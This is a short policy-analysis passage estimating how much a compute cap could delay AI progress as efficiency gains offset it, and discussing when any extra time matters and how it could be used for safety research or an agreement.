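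A cap on compute may be enough to delay AI development even if efficiency gains gradually offset it. Suppose that, without a cap, compute grows fivefold and efficiency threefold in a year, a combined gain of 15-fold. Developers limited to a tenth of today's compute would need a 150-fold gain in efficiency to reach the same point. At threefold a year, that would take about 4.6 years, a delay of 3.6 years, although they could match today's models after 2.1 years. If efficiency grew 60-fold a year, they could match today's models in about seven months, but they would still need about two years to get as far as uncapped developers would in one.

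These figures assume that nobody breaks the cap and that efficiency improves equally fast with and without it. They also show why the cap would fail if it were permanent and fixed. If efficiency kept improving at a steady rate, developers under the cap would eventually reach any level of capability that uncapped developers could reach. MIRI wants a treaty that might last for decades, so it can't rely on a fixed cap.

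When the extra time comes also matters. Lifland and colleagues calculate that holding AI research to a constant share of compute gains most of the extra time while models are still relatively weak. They would prefer to gain it later, when the risks are greater and AI systems can help more with safety work. A two-year cap could delay the most dangerous stage but leave less time to deal with it, because developers could rush through that stage if the cap ended suddenly and progress then jumped.

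A closed season helps a fishery even if people do nothing else, because the fish breed while the boats are in port. A delay in AI helps only if people use it to make AI safer or to reach an agreement. Carlsmith notes that one difficulty in restraining AI is leaving room for the safety research that the delay is meant to allow time for.
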